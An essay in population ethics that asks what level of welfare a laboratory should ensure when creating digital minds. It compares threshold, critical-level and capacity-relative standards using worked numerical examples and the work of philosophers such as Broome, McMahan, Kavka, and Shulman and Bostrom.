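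On Frick's view there is therefore a reason to choose the most welfare, but other considerations can outweigh it. Frick also allows this reason to weaken as lives get better, so that raising a life from very happy to extremely happy may matter less than an equal gain lower down. If D costs the same as C, nothing counts against building D, and if it costs 5% more, its 29-point advantage would probably still justify the expense. If D costs ten times as much, the reason to build it could be outweighed, and the laboratory could then build C without doing anything wrong. It could also build nothing.

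A defender of the threshold can question whether there is always reason to do better. Frick himself notes that a person can keep a promise completely, whereas we can always imagine a happier life. If what creators owe is more like a promise or a debt, with a fixed amount to deliver, they owe nothing more once a mind has enough. But Frick holds that if we care about people for their own sake, we have reason to want their lives to go as well as possible, and to regret a mediocre life even if it could not have been better.

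That seems right about C once C exists. It is less clear why wishing C's life were better gives us a reason to have built D, since building D would have done nothing for C. Frick answers that creating the happier person brings the world closer to how we would want it to be, given who exists in it. He supports this with another case about promises, in which I can make one person a promise I would mostly keep, or make someone else the same kind of promise and keep it completely. He thinks I have reason to make the second promise. That judgment gives anyone who shares it good grounds for preferring D, but the argument will probably not persuade someone who thinks neither promise is the better one to make.

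### More than one line

Sufficientarians can also reduce their indifference to gains above the line by drawing further lines. Benbaji describes a case where one person lives in bliss and another is barely above the threshold, and sufficientarians have no special reason to help the second person first. Crisp replies that sufficientarians can raise the threshold until such cases no longer trouble us. Benbaji thinks this works if people's priority fades gradually as they approach the line, but fails for Crisp, who would have to prefer a tiny benefit to someone just below a very high line over a large benefit to many people just above it.

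With several lines, different levels of welfare can have different degrees of priority. Timmer notes that Benbaji and Robert Huseby both take this approach and give the lowest range the greatest priority. Benbaji's lines concern personhood, pain and luxury, while Huseby draws a lower line at subsistence and an upper one at contentment.

Suppose that, in choosing among the four designs, the laboratory may never build below 10, must aim for 30 if it can do so at a reasonable cost, and may choose freely above 30. It would then have to build D if D cost the same as C or 5% more, but could build C if D cost ten times as much. Weber's ratio gives the same results, and the line at 10 still rules out any design below it.

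Adding a second line at 30 still leaves the rule indifferent to some gains. Suppose the laboratory can build either C, at 11, or a design at 29 for the same price, and nothing better. Neither reaches 30, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the second design, although it scores 18 points higher. The rule would also treat 31 and 60 as equally good choices. More lines would make the gaps smaller, but each would need its own justification. If the laboratory drew a line at every point on the scale, every gain would matter and nothing would remain of the negative thesis. A second line is therefore worth having only if something important happens there, such as a mind becoming able to form relationships, and it needs to be combined with some concern for gains between the lines.

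### Parents and developers

Most people do not think parents must do the best they can for their children. Parker (2007), in *The best possible child*, holds that prospective parents have important obligations concerning the lives their children will have, but that a duty to have the child with the best chance of the best life describes these obligations poorly. Sparrow offers reasons that we can test against the laboratory's case.

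One objection to requiring parents to maximize their children's welfare is that it would take over the parents' lives. They would have to spend all their disposable income on their children's education and upbringing, and teach them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. We don't criticise parents who fall short of this, and we don't expect people to wait to have children until they can offer ideal circumstances. Sparrow infers that if parents need not maximize the welfare of a child they already have, they surely need not do so when choosing which child to have.

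These examples all involve a cost to the parents. They support a developer's refusal to pay ten times more, particularly if paying would mean abandoning other worthwhile work. They give much less support to refusing to pay 5% more, and none to refusing an improvement at the same price. Parents choosing between two equally cheap and convenient schools, one far better than the other, would be wrong to pick the worse one for no reason. If creators' duties resemble parents' duties to existing children, as Sparrow suggests, then a developer must make improvements that cost nothing.

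Parents may still have other kinds of reasons. Sparrow mentions that they might want to leave the choice to chance, avoid taking part in human enhancement, or have a particular type of child for reasons unrelated to how well its life will go. The first two don't apply to a developer who specifies a mind's memory and temperament, because it has already given up on chance and is designing a mind whichever option it chooses. Wanting a particular type of mind is a more serious reason, because C might be better at the work the company needs done. But choosing D would then mean forgoing that benefit, so the company can't count it as a reason for C and also say that the two designs cost the same.

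Sparrow's doubts about what "best" means apply more directly. If a good life is simply a pleasant one, we should engineer children to live in permanent ecstasy. If it means getting what one wants, we should make children easy to please, perhaps by selecting genes that dampen ambition or curiosity. He finds both conclusions absurd and thinks more plausible lists of what makes a life good are too controversial to support an obligation. A digital mind would probably be easier to alter than a child, so a developer told to maximize welfare could make a serious mistake by maximizing the wrong thing.

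This is a good reason for a developer to distrust a high score on one theory of welfare. The developer may choose C if D looks better only on the assumption that pleasure is all that matters. But this reason does not justify indifference when D is better on every theory the developer takes seriously. Suppose the two minds would have the same character and the same kind of life, except that D's would last longer and contain more of everything that makes C's worth living. The dispute about what makes a life good would then not affect the choice, and if both cost the same, the developer would have no good reason to build C.

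## What happens when a threshold is used to compare whole groups of minds?

A laboratory that can create many minds has to decide how many to create and how to divide its resources among them. The threshold standard doesn't settle either question. If the threshold is a welfare level of 10, the standard permits both 1,000 minds at level 11 and 20 minds at level 40, because every mind in either group has enough. Judging which group would be better requires a way to rank whole groups, and philosophers have built thresholds into such rankings in several ways.

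### Helping the person nearest the line

The headcount principle ranks groups by how many of their members have enough. It seems sensible in Frankfurt's case of the ten people and forty units, but cruel in a case from Liam Shields. Suppose the threshold is 100, which is very well off, and 1 is extremely badly off. One person is at 99 and another is at 1, and we can give either 1 unit to the first or 98 units to the second. The headcount principle favours giving the 1 unit to the person at 99, because that person would then reach the threshold, while the 98 units would only bring the other person to 99. Critics call this an *upward transfer*, since the better-off person gains at the expense of the worse-off one. A regulator who scored companies by how many of their minds had enough would encourage such transfers, because a company would score best by helping the minds just below the threshold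 and neglecting the most miserable ones.

Timmer thinks Shields's case counts only against people who let the headcount override everything else. He reads the headcount principle as giving one reason among others. If having enough is valuable in itself, as sufficientarians believe, an outcome in which one more person has enough must be better in at least one respect, even if it is worse overall. Sufficientarians could weigh that reason against the needs of the worst off, or use it only to break ties between outcomes that are equally good for people below the threshold.

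Whether this works depends on how much weight the headcount gets. Suppose each unit counts for 1 and reaching the threshold earns a bonus. Helping the person at 99 is then worth 1 plus the bonus, and helping the person at 1 is worth 98, so any bonus below 97 gives the answer Shields wants. But a bonus of 20 would still favour giving 1 unit to the person at 99 over giving 20 units to the person at 1. Timmer replies to a similar worry that a principle that is implausible as the whole truth can still be plausible as part of it. That is logically fair, but his weighted headcount still makes value jump at the threshold, so he needs to answer Segall's question about what the bonus is for.

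### Should people below the line always come first?

Most sufficientarians now avoid upward transfers by trying to bring everyone as close to the line as possible, with special attention to those furthest below it. But many still give gains below the line absolute precedence over gains above it, which philosophers call *lexical priority*. Knight (2021) argues in *Enough is too much* that such priority is excessive even if the line matters.

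Suppose again that the line is at 100, and we can have either one person at 200 and another at 99, or both at 100. Lexical priority favours the equal outcome, in which one person has 100 fewer units so that the other can have one more. With ten people at 200 and one at 99, it still favours having all eleven at 100, a loss of 1,000 units for a gain of one. The verdict would be the same with billions of people at 200. A sufficientarian who ranks equality below sufficiency cannot defend it on the grounds that the outcome is equal, though some readers may like the outcome for that reason.

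Crisp tries to soften the view by giving absolute priority only to benefits that are not trivial. Knight answers that there must then be a size at which benefits stop being trivial, and an infinitesimal increase to that size would take a benefit from carrying almost no weight to outweighing every possible gain above the threshold. Views with a separate threshold for each area of life, such as Axelsen and Nielsen's, face this problem in every area, since a tiny shortfall in any one takes precedence over everything above the thresholds.

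Robert Huseby defends lexical priority on the grounds that, without it, enough minor disappointments could outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain. Knight thinks we already accept some trade-offs of this kind. He imagines an airport that can replace its shabbiest terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but a handful of builders would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks it would be right to go ahead. His alternative, which he calls weighted sufficientarianism, treats bringing people up to the line as one important goal to balance against others. Its defenders must then explain how much weight that goal has.

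Zameska (2020), in *The Sufficientarian Alternative*, defends lexical priority with a case from Benbaji. A disease will kill 100,000 young people within two days. We can either cure one of them, who would then live a normal life, or give each of the 100,000 one very pleasant day. Benbaji stipulates that the pleasant days contain more total welfare, so adding up benefits favors them, which Zameska finds deeply counterintuitive. Zameska's own rule first minimizes the number of people below the line, then their total shortfall, and only then considers welfare above the line, so it favors curing the one patient.

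Zameska's rule also gives an uncomfortable result in a case of Arneson's. We can either raise millions of people from hellish lives almost to the threshold or give a tiny benefit to one person just below it. Under the rule, we should help the one person. Zameska admits that this is counterintuitive too, but argues that every theory has such results in extreme cases and that lexical priority has fewer of them. This supports lexical priority less than it seems to, because someone can deny that tiny benefits add up without limit and still reject a threshold. For example, if we cure one patient because a whole life matters so much more than a day, we can save the young person in Benbaji's case and still help the millions in Arneson's.

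### A crowded world just above the line

All these cases hold the number of people fixed. Casal also objected that the headcount principle treats creating more people with enough as an improvement. It therefore favours a large population with lives just above the threshold over a smaller one with far better lives.

The same thing happens with digital minds. Suppose a data centre can run either 1,000 minds at 11 or 20 minds at 40. Counting only the minds that meet the threshold favours the larger group by 1,000 to 20. It would also favour 21 minds at exactly 10 over 20 minds at 40. Adding a million miserable minds at −5 to the group of 21 would leave the count at 21 to 20.

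Zameska's rule avoids that last result because it first compares how many minds are below the line. But when the number of minds varies, it has the strange consequence that one mind at −1,000 is better than two minds at 9, because only one falls short.

Economists and philosophers have a smoother way of handling numbers. In 1984 Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed *critical-level utilitarianism*, which subtracts a fixed critical level *c* from the welfare of each life and adds up the results:

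value of a group = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

A life above *c* makes the world better, a life below *c* makes it worse, and a life at *c* leaves the world's value unchanged. If *c* is 10, the data centre's options compare as follows.

| Minds created | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 11 | 1,000 × (11 − 10) | 1,000 |
| 20 at 40 | 20 × (40 − 10) | 600 |
| One at −5 | −5 − 10 | −15 |
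| Two at 1 | 2 × (1 − 10) | −18 |
| None | | 0 |

Under critical-level utilitarianism, a mind's contribution to the total does not jump at the critical level, *c*. A mind at 9.99 subtracts 0.01 and a mind at 10.01 adds 0.01, so Arneson's complaint about small differences does not apply. When the laboratory will create the same number of minds whatever it chooses, *c* makes no difference, because it subtracts the same amount from every option. A laboratory building a single mind would therefore choose D, as a maximizer would. The critical level matters only when the options differ in the number of minds, which includes the choice between building one mind and building none.

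The 1,000 minds at 11 still beat the 20 at 40, however, and 60,001 minds at 10.01 would too, by a hundredth of a point. This resembles what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population with wonderful lives, there is a much larger population that is better even though every life in it is barely worth living. Critical-level utilitarianism with *c* at 10 avoids Parfit's conclusion, because no number of minds at 1 could have a positive value, but it accepts a similar conclusion about lives barely above 10. How troubling that is depends on how good a life at 10 is, and a defender could make it less troubling by raising *c*.

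Raising *c* makes another problem worse. The table ranks one mind at −5, whose life is bad for it, above two minds at 1, whose lives are slightly good for them. This is an instance of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The laboratory could build nothing, which is better than either, but the ranking is hard to accept even as a comparison between two bad choices. It gets harder to accept as the good lives get better. One mind at −5 also beats sixteen minds at 9, whose combined value is −16. Bykvist (2007) describes a dilemma in which setting the critical level at that of a fairly good life means a population of miserable lives can be better than a much larger population of good ones, while lowering the level makes the repugnant conclusion more troublesome. According to *Thresholds,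 critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021), critical-level utilitarianism implies the sadistic conclusion if *c* is above zero and the repugnant conclusion if it is not.

The choice of *c* can also be called arbitrary, and the objection to its exact value is more serious here. The larger group in the data centre has 980 more minds than the smaller one, so each unit added to *c* lowers its total by 980 points more. The larger group is better if *c* is 10 and worse if *c* is 10.5. The ranking reverses at about 10.41, and nobody who defends a critical level could claim to know it that precisely.

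### Shortfalls first, then everything else

A sufficientarian could object that critical-level utilitarianism lets a surplus for some minds make up for a shortfall for others. In the table's terms, 16 minds at 11 more than compensate for one at −5. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, combine the critical level with absolute priority for those below the line. Their rule works in two steps:

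1. Add up the shortfalls of everyone below the line. The group with the smaller total is better.
2. If the totals are equal, add up the surpluses of everyone at or above the line. The group with the larger total is better.

The rule also gives deeper shortfalls extra weight, but unweighted totals are enough to show how it works. Neither the group of 1,000 minds at 11 nor the group of 20 minds at 40 includes anyone below 10, so they tie on the first step, and the second step favours the larger group by 1,000 to 600. The single mind at −5 has a shortfall of 15 and the two minds at 1 have a total shortfall of 18, so the single miserable mind is again the better choice. Giving deep shortfalls extra weight could reverse that result, but some larger number of minds at 1 would restore it.

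The rule therefore agrees with critical-level utilitarianism in all the cases in the table and differs when a group has members on both sides of the line. Suppose the laboratory could create a million minds at 40 along with one at 9.99. Critical-level utilitarianism gives this a value of almost 30 million. Under the two-step rule it is worse than creating nobody, because it adds a shortfall of 0.01. This makes Knight's objection to absolute priority much more serious for a company that makes minds in large numbers. Even with a safety margin that kept 98% of its minds at or above 10, a company that made a million would create about 20,000 below the line. Under the rule, creating the million would be worse than creating nobody, and so would a far more careful programme that let one mind fall below 10. A mind at 9.99 has a life that is good for it, so it is an odd reason for such a strict rule,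 though some people might welcome the strictness.

Bossert and colleagues therefore separate two numbers that sufficientarians usually treat as one: the line below which people have priority, and the critical level at which adding a life makes no difference. They prove that if a ranking counts it as an improvement whenever someone gains and nobody loses, the critical level cannot be lower than the line. Suppose the line is 10 and the critical level is 8. Adding a mind at 9 would then count as an improvement for the group below the line. Raising that mind to 11 would take it out of the group and cancel the improvement. Because the group below the line has absolute priority, the ranking would count this change as a loss, although nobody is worse off.

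But the critical level can be higher than the line, which allows a way out of Bykvist's dilemma. Bossert and colleagues show that their rankings avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions if and only if the line is at zero and the critical level is above zero. With the line at 0 and the critical level at 10, creating the two minds at 1 is better than creating the mind at −5, because only the mind at −5 is below the line. Creating nobody is still better than creating the two, since each falls 9 points short of the critical level.

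Absolute priority is easier to defend at zero than at 10, because a mind below zero has a life that is bad for it. But a million minds at 40 still cannot make up for one mind at −0.01, even though one more pleasant hour might bring that mind up to zero. The 1,000 minds at 11 still rank above the 20 at 40, so lowering the threshold does not lessen the problem of Casal's crowded world.

### A blurred level or a range of levels

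In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome also looked for a level somewhere above a life barely worth living, but he thought its position was vague. On his view, as Vallentyne summarizes it in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, adding a life above the vague level makes things better and adding one below it makes things worse. Broome is a supervaluationist, so for him a comparison is definitely true only if it holds at every acceptable level.

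Suppose the acceptable levels run from 8 to 12. At 8, the 1,000 minds at 11 are worth 3,000 and the 20 minds at 40 are worth 640. At 12, the figures are −1,000 and 560. It is therefore indeterminate which group is better, which seems reasonable when moving the level from 10 to 10.5 reverses the ranking. But vagueness doesn't help with the two minds at 1. One mind at −5 is better than those two whenever the level is above 7, so the sadistic result is definitely true if every acceptable level is between 8 and 12. To avoid that, Broome would have to extend the range down to 7 or lower. If the range reached zero, it would no longer be definitely false that a million minds at 1 are better than 20 minds at 40.

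Broome began with the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world is often neutral at many levels of welfare. He gave it up reluctantly. Rabinowicz tries to save it in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009). Suppose the neutral levels run from 0 to 10. If adding a mind at 5 made a world exactly as good as the original, adding one at 8 would too. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, but the one with the mind at 8 is plainly better. So Rabinowicz says that the world with the extra mind is *incommensurate* with the world without it, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

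With a neutral range, we can calculate each group's value at every critical level in the range and call one group better only if it has the higher value at all of them. One mind at −5 has a higher value than two minds at 1 if the level is 10 but a lower value if it is 0, so neither group is better and the sadistic conclusion no longer follows. A million minds at 1 are also not better than 20 minds at 40. But the 1,000 minds at 11 have a higher value than the 20 at every level up to 10, so the larger group is still better unless the range extends past 10.41.

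Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, examine another way of leaving some groups unranked. They use a single critical level, but when the groups differ in size, the better group's total welfare, measured from that level, must lead by a set margin. If the margin grows in proportion to the difference in size, the result is the same as with a range. If it is constant, the hard cases recur with larger groups. With a critical level of 10 and a margin of 500, the 1,000 minds at 11 lead the 20 at 40 by only 400, so neither group is better. If both groups are ten times larger, the lead is 4,000 and the crowded world is better. Similarly, 200 minds at −5 would be better than 400 at 1, because the lead is 600.

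Broome has several objections to a neutral range. One is that incommensurate options usually involve a clash of different values, as when Sartre's student was torn between patriotism and love of his family. Adding a mind involves only different amounts of one kind of value, so it is unclear why it should make options incommensurate. Broome also argues that a range with vague edges cannot have a clear middle. If the upper edge lies vaguely around a welfare level of 10, it is indeterminate whether adding a mind at that level makes the world better, although it definitely does not make it worse. Broome thinks this combination is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether it is worse. Rabinowicz notes that few philosophers accept this principle, and his *Incommensurability and Vagueness* sets out a formal model in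 which vagueness and incommensurability exist together.

Broome thinks the most serious objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a company lowers an existing mind's welfare from 20 to 16 and creates a new mind at 8. The loss is bad and the new mind is neutral, so the combined change ought to be bad. But at a critical level of 0 the change is worth +4, and at 10 it is worth −6, so the range implies that the world is neither better nor worse. Adding a neutral mind can also stop a gain from making the world better. If the existing mind gains 4 points and the new mind is at 3, the change is worth +7 at one end of the range and −3 at the other.

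The effect grows with the number of new minds. If the company created 1,000 minds at 8, the result would not count as worse as long as existing beings lost less than 8,000 points in total. Qizilbash argues in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* that some versions of the neutral range can withstand Broome's objections. On these versions, a world with an added life in the range is "on a par" with the world without it. Even so, a regulator who used such a range could not object on the basis of the total alone when a company made existing minds worse off while creating many new ones. The regulator would need a separate rule against harming those who already exist.

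## Should the bar be the same for every mind or be set by human lives?

In the rankings of whole groups, a welfare of 11 was assumed to mean the same thing for every mind. That is reasonable for a thousand copies of one design, but harder to accept when one mind resembles a mouse, another resembles a person, and a third can do things that no person can. A *fixed bar* holds every mind to the same level of welfare. A *human-relative bar* holds every mind to a level defined by how well human lives go. Under a *capacity-relative bar*, a mind's life must be good for a mind of its kind.

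### A scale for very different minds

A regulator with a fixed bar at 10 needs a scale whose zero and unit mean the same for every mind. Researchers have not built such a scale even for humans. Some surveys ask people to place their lives on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. According to *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, social scientists sometimes treat the middle of such a ladder as the neutral point. That would make most lives bad, since most people place themselves below the middle, but people probably regard lives well below it as worth living.

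Comparing species is harder. If honey bees have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, these might be as intense as ours or only a fraction as intense. Clues could include the number of neurons that process such feelings and the role feelings play in an animal's learning and decisions. The Institute leaves open whether any of these methods would work for minds that run on computer hardware.

Economists can measure how strongly an agent wants things by looking at the gambles it would accept, but this doesn't give them a common unit for comparing agents. If a function *u* describes the agent's choices, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that the strength of a preference therefore makes sense only in relation to the same agent's other preferences, and that comparing two agents requires additional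 structure. One approach adjusts each agent's utility scale so that all agents have an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom object that this might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind.

A similar dispute concerns *welfare capacity*, the span between the worst and the best life that a given kind of mind can have. Many people assume that a mouse's capacity is much smaller than a human's. The philosopher Tatjana Višak rejects theories of welfare on which animals are always far worse off than we are, because they would require anyone who gives priority to the worse off to direct resources to animals on a huge scale. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* cautions utilitarians who think their theory is better confirmed than the claim that animals' capacities are similar to ours. Part of the evidence for utilitarianism is that it fits common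 moral judgments. If it fits them only when animals' capacities are small, citing that fit as evidence assumes the point in dispute.

### How digital minds could do better than humans

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from *super-patients*, whose interests would count for more than a human's equally strong interests. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, but not all of these would make an individual mind better off.

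| Path | What digital minds could have | Would each mind be better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Fast, cheap copying, and so far greater numbers | No |
| Cost of living | The same standard of living for fewer resources | Not by itself |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year | Yes, if the extra experience is good |
| Hedonic skew | More pleasure and less pain, with no boredom | Yes, if pleasure matters |
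| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce | Yes, if pleasure matters |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants that are trivially easy to satisfy | Only if welfare is getting what one wants |
| Preference strength | Much stronger wants | The same, and only if strengths are comparable |
| Objective goods | Greater knowledge, achievement and friendship | Yes, if such things are good in themselves |
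| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than ours | It depends on how welfare grows with size |

The argument that created minds could have a greater hedonic range than humans comes from evolution. Someone who stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An engineer would not face that constraint and might build a mind whose pleasures were as good as our worst pains are bad.

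Several of these paths depend on disputed theories of welfare. A mind whose only wish was that at least fourteen stars exist would have everything it wanted, but few people would envy its life. Some philosophers exclude such preferences as unreasonable, for the same reason that they distrust engineered contentment. Shulman and Bostrom describe many paths, and their case does not need all of them to work. Faster thinking alone could give some created minds much better lives than any human has, as long as the extra experience was good.

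### Three minds and three bars

Three imaginary minds show how much the choice of bar matters. The example assumes that their welfare can be measured on one scale, which is generous given the objections above, and the figures are again illustrative. The human-relative bar is 25, the welfare of the median human life. The capacity-relative bar is half the welfare of the best life possible for a mind of that kind.

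| Mind | Best possible life | Actual life | Fixed bar | Human-relative bar | Capacity-relative bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-like | 2 | 1.5 | forbidden (10) | forbidden (25) | permitted (1) |
| Human-like | 50 | 20 | permitted (10) | forbidden (25) | forbidden (25) |
| Far greater | 1,000 | 200 | permitted (10) | permitted (25) | forbidden (500) |

The capacity-relative bar is measured upwards from zero, so it doesn't depend on how bad a mind's life could be. If the bar were instead set halfway between the worst and best lives a mind could have, it would be zero for a human-like mind whose welfare could range from −50 to 50.

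The bars give different results for every mind in the table. Only the worst off of the three passes the capacity-relative bar. The far greater mind fails it, even though its life is eight times as good as the median human's.

### Contented simple minds

The case for a fixed bar is that a life at welfare level 10 is equally good for any mind that lives it. If that level is good enough for one mind, it is hard to see why it would not be good enough for another. A fixed bar also gives a company no reason to argue about which kind of mind its product is, because every kind has to reach the same level.

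The trouble with a fixed bar at 10 is that it forbids creating a mouse-like mind, even one that would be warm, fed, unafraid and playful. Such a mind might have a life three quarters as good as the best it could have, but nothing the laboratory did would bring it anywhere near 10. The same bar would presumably forbid breeding pet mice, however well their owners treated them.

Steinbock's reasons for a line above zero, such as the value of learning and relationships, do not justify applying that line to a mouse. A human child without these things lacks something that people normally have and need, but mice do not normally have or need a career or a circle of friends. Lowering the fixed bar to 1 would let the laboratory create a human-like mind at 1.5, whose life would be barely better than nothing. So no single bar would allow the contented mouse and also rule out that human-like life.

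Someone who shares Višak's view can defend the fixed bar by changing the scale so that the best life of every kind scores 50. The mouse-like mind then scores 37.5, the human-like mind 20 and the far greater mind exactly 10, so all three pass. But on this scale a fixed bar at 10 is the same as a capacity-relative bar at a fifth of each kind's best life, so choosing this scale settles the dispute between the two bars.

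### Judging a life by what its subject could have

The best argument for a capacity-relative bar comes from work on animals and disability. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) separates a being's level of well-being from its *fortune*, which is how well its life is going by the appropriate standard for that being. A dog may be flourishing at a fairly low level of well-being that would leave a human adult very badly off. McMahan imagines that a stroke reduces Bertrand Russell to the mental life of a contented dog, which would be terrible for Russell even though a dog in a similar state would be doing well.

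The hard part is finding the appropriate standard. McMahan rejects using the species median because at times most human lives have been short and miserable, and we want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate at those times. He then considers four other accounts, each of which has problems when applied to digital minds.

- The Species Norm Account compares a being's well-being with what the normal capacities of its species make possible. McMahan objects that if intelligent, genetically engineered chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered the others, ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate without any change in their lives. Digital minds have no species, and if a product line took its place, a company could change the norm by making enough copies of a new model.
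- The Individual Possibility Account uses the highest capacities with which that same individual could have come into existence. If genetic enhancement can raise a being's capacities without replacing it with someone else, all animals are unfortunate, and so are all of us. Engineers could presumably have given almost any digital mind more memory.
- The Peak Capacity Account uses the highest capacities the being has ever had. This explains why Russell is unfortunate, but not why we pity an infant whose brain damage stops its development before it has acquired those capacities.
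- The Native Potential Account adds the capacities that the being had the built-in potential to develop. McMahan prefers this one, but says he cannot draw a principled line between a being's own potential and what others could add to it.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest where such a line might go for AI systems, though they are writing about moral status. Discovering how to turn a boulder into a superintelligence would not show that every boulder has the relevant kind of potential. A system held back only by an arbitrary limit on its performance has much more of it than an algorithm that would need an enormous increase in computing power. This ranks systems by their potential but sets no cut-off, so two engineers could still disagree about how good a life their system has the potential to live.

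McMahan's approach has also drawn criticism from opposite directions. Grau's *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* argues that because McMahan allows comparisons with others to affect fortune in some cases, he should accept species as a legitimate comparison too. *Overall Lifelong Fortune* argues that McMahan's later version of the theory fails for the same basic reason he rejected the Species Norm Account.

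Peter Vallentyne reached a similar idea in 2005, starting from equality. Most animals are worse off than most humans, so egalitarians seem committed to a large transfer of resources from us to them. He called this the "Problematic Conclusion". According to a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, he proposed that egalitarians should instead compare fortune, his term for well-being relative to cognitive capacities. The mouse-like mind at three quarters of its best life would then have no claim to resources from a person at half of theirs.

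Vallentyne's repair works for simple minds but causes trouble for much greater ones. A person at 26 is above half of the best human life, whereas the far greater mind at 200 has only a fifth of what it could have. A society that compared fortunes would therefore have to help the greater mind first. The example recalls McMahan's remark that people pitied Michael Jackson during his troubles because they assumed that a star entertainer with anything less than perfect bliss must be deprived.

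The capacity-relative bar has one practical advantage. Because it compares each mind only with itself, different kinds of minds don't need a shared unit of welfare. Doubling every score for mouse-like minds would turn 1.5 out of 2 into 3 out of 4, which is still three quarters. But the bar does need a fixed zero point. Adding 20 to every score for human-like minds would turn 20 out of 50 (40%) into 40 out of 70 (57%), and the human-like mind would pass.

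It is hard to say what the best possible life is for a digital mind, even once the zero point is fixed. Suppose a mind gains half a point for each year it experiences, and the bar is half the value of its best possible life. If it can live for 100 years, its best life is worth 50 points and the bar is 25. But software need not wear out. If the same mind could run for 10,000 years, its best life would be worth 5,000 points and the bar would be 2,500, so 200 good years, worth 100 points, would fall far short. Shulman and Bostrom think that erasing a mind early could be a serious deprivation if it was capable of a very long life, and they expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds often. That may be a reason to keep a mind running, but it would be strange if the possibility of a longer life made a long and happy one unacceptable from the start.

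### Shrinking the capacity

A company could also pass the capacity-relative bar by making its minds capable of less. The human-like mind in the table fails with a life of 20 because its best possible life is 50, which sets its bar at 25. Suppose the engineers remove a talent for music that it would never have had a chance to use, and its best possible life falls to 40. The bar falls to 20 and the mind passes, though its life is the same. Improvements can have the opposite effect. A mind with a life of 26 and a best possible life of 50 passes, but a design with a life of 35 and a best possible life of 80 fails, because its bar is 40.

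Under McMahan's theory, a company could not excuse a mind's poor life by damaging the mind. McMahan describes an enhanced chimpanzee that suffers brain damage and then lives contentedly as an ordinary chimpanzee. He counts it as unfortunate because it once had higher capacities. But if engineers give a mind lower capacities from the start, it never has the higher ones and so loses nothing.

A related problem appears in human reproduction. McMahan's *Wrongful Life* discusses a case in which a negligent physician assures a couple that they run no risk of passing on a genetic defect. The man is a carrier, and the couple conceive a child with moderately severe cognitive impairments. Suppose the child has a life close to the best that his own capacities allow. His life would meet a capacity-relative bar, but most people would still think that the physician's mistake mattered for reasons beyond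 the couple's disappointment.

This does not refute McMahan's theory, because he thinks we evaluate beings in two ways. We rank some kinds of being above others by their psychological capacities, and we separately judge how well an individual is doing for one of its kind. He says that it is better to be a higher kind of being but no misfortune not to be one, and that we do not count ourselves unfortunate because we are not gods. He developed this theory to decide who is entitled to compensation, not which beings to create. A laboratory that reduces the capacities of the minds it designs might therefore make no unfortunate minds and still choose badly. The capacity-relative bar does not help us assess that choice, because it takes as given the kind of mind, which is what the laboratory is choosing.

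### An ordinary human life

Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells an example by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a couple who want a $50,000 yacht agree to produce a child as a slave for a wealthy man. In this version, the master is fairly enlightened and the child grows up with a life worth living. He does not wish he had never been born, and the couple would not have had him without the contract. Under a welfare threshold of zero, creating him is therefore not wrong.

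In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka answers that the slave has a *restricted life*, one that is significantly deficient in one or more of the main respects that generally make human lives valuable. Such a life can still be worth living, but Kavka thinks there is a moral objection to creating it. This is the strongest argument for a human-relative bar. The slave child lacks freedom, and people understand how that affects a life without having to quantify it. A digital mind with human-like abilities that spent its whole existence doing work it could never refuse would also have a restricted life, even if it enjoyed most of its days.

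Kazez changes Kavka's story to test whether the couple went wrong simply by using the child as a means to buy a yacht. In the new version, every child in one state becomes a slave at eighteen, and every child in a neighbouring state is free. A couple from the free state conceive while visiting the slave state because they want a child now, though they could have waited until they got home. Their choice still looks wrong, even though they are not using the child to get money.

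Kazez also thinks no principle here should condemn enslaved Americans for having children before abolition. Rendall, who builds on Kavka's article, holds that children should have a certain minimum level of well-being whenever possible. Enslaved parents, unlike the visiting couple, could not have had a child who would be free. But if "whenever possible" excuses those parents, it might also excuse a laboratory that only knows how to make restricted minds. The difference has to lie in the value of having a family. A law requiring enslaved people to remain childless would add to the wrong done to them, while a ban on restricted minds would only deprive a company of a product.

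Kavka's standard is much easier to defend than a median. About half of all people fall below the median, so setting the bar there, at 25, would forbid about half of all births if it applied to parents. If it applied only to digital minds, a company could not create the human-like mind at 20, although a couple may have a child who will be just as well off. Kavka's standard rules out only lives with significant deficiencies, which most lives below the median do not have.

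The median also changes with circumstances. If a plague lowered it from 25 to 5, a company would be permitted to create minds at 6, just as McMahan's short and miserable periods would make miserable people count as well off. A regulator could avoid this by using the median at a chosen date, but the bar would then be fixed at 25 for historical reasons. In the comments under Kazez's post, one reader proposes that parents should not have children whose lives will be significantly worse than their own. This would excuse the enslaved parents, but another commenter objects that it would forbid people with fantastic lives from having a child with an average one. Applied to created minds, the proposal would make a laboratory's standard depend on how happy its engineers are, which would be even odder.

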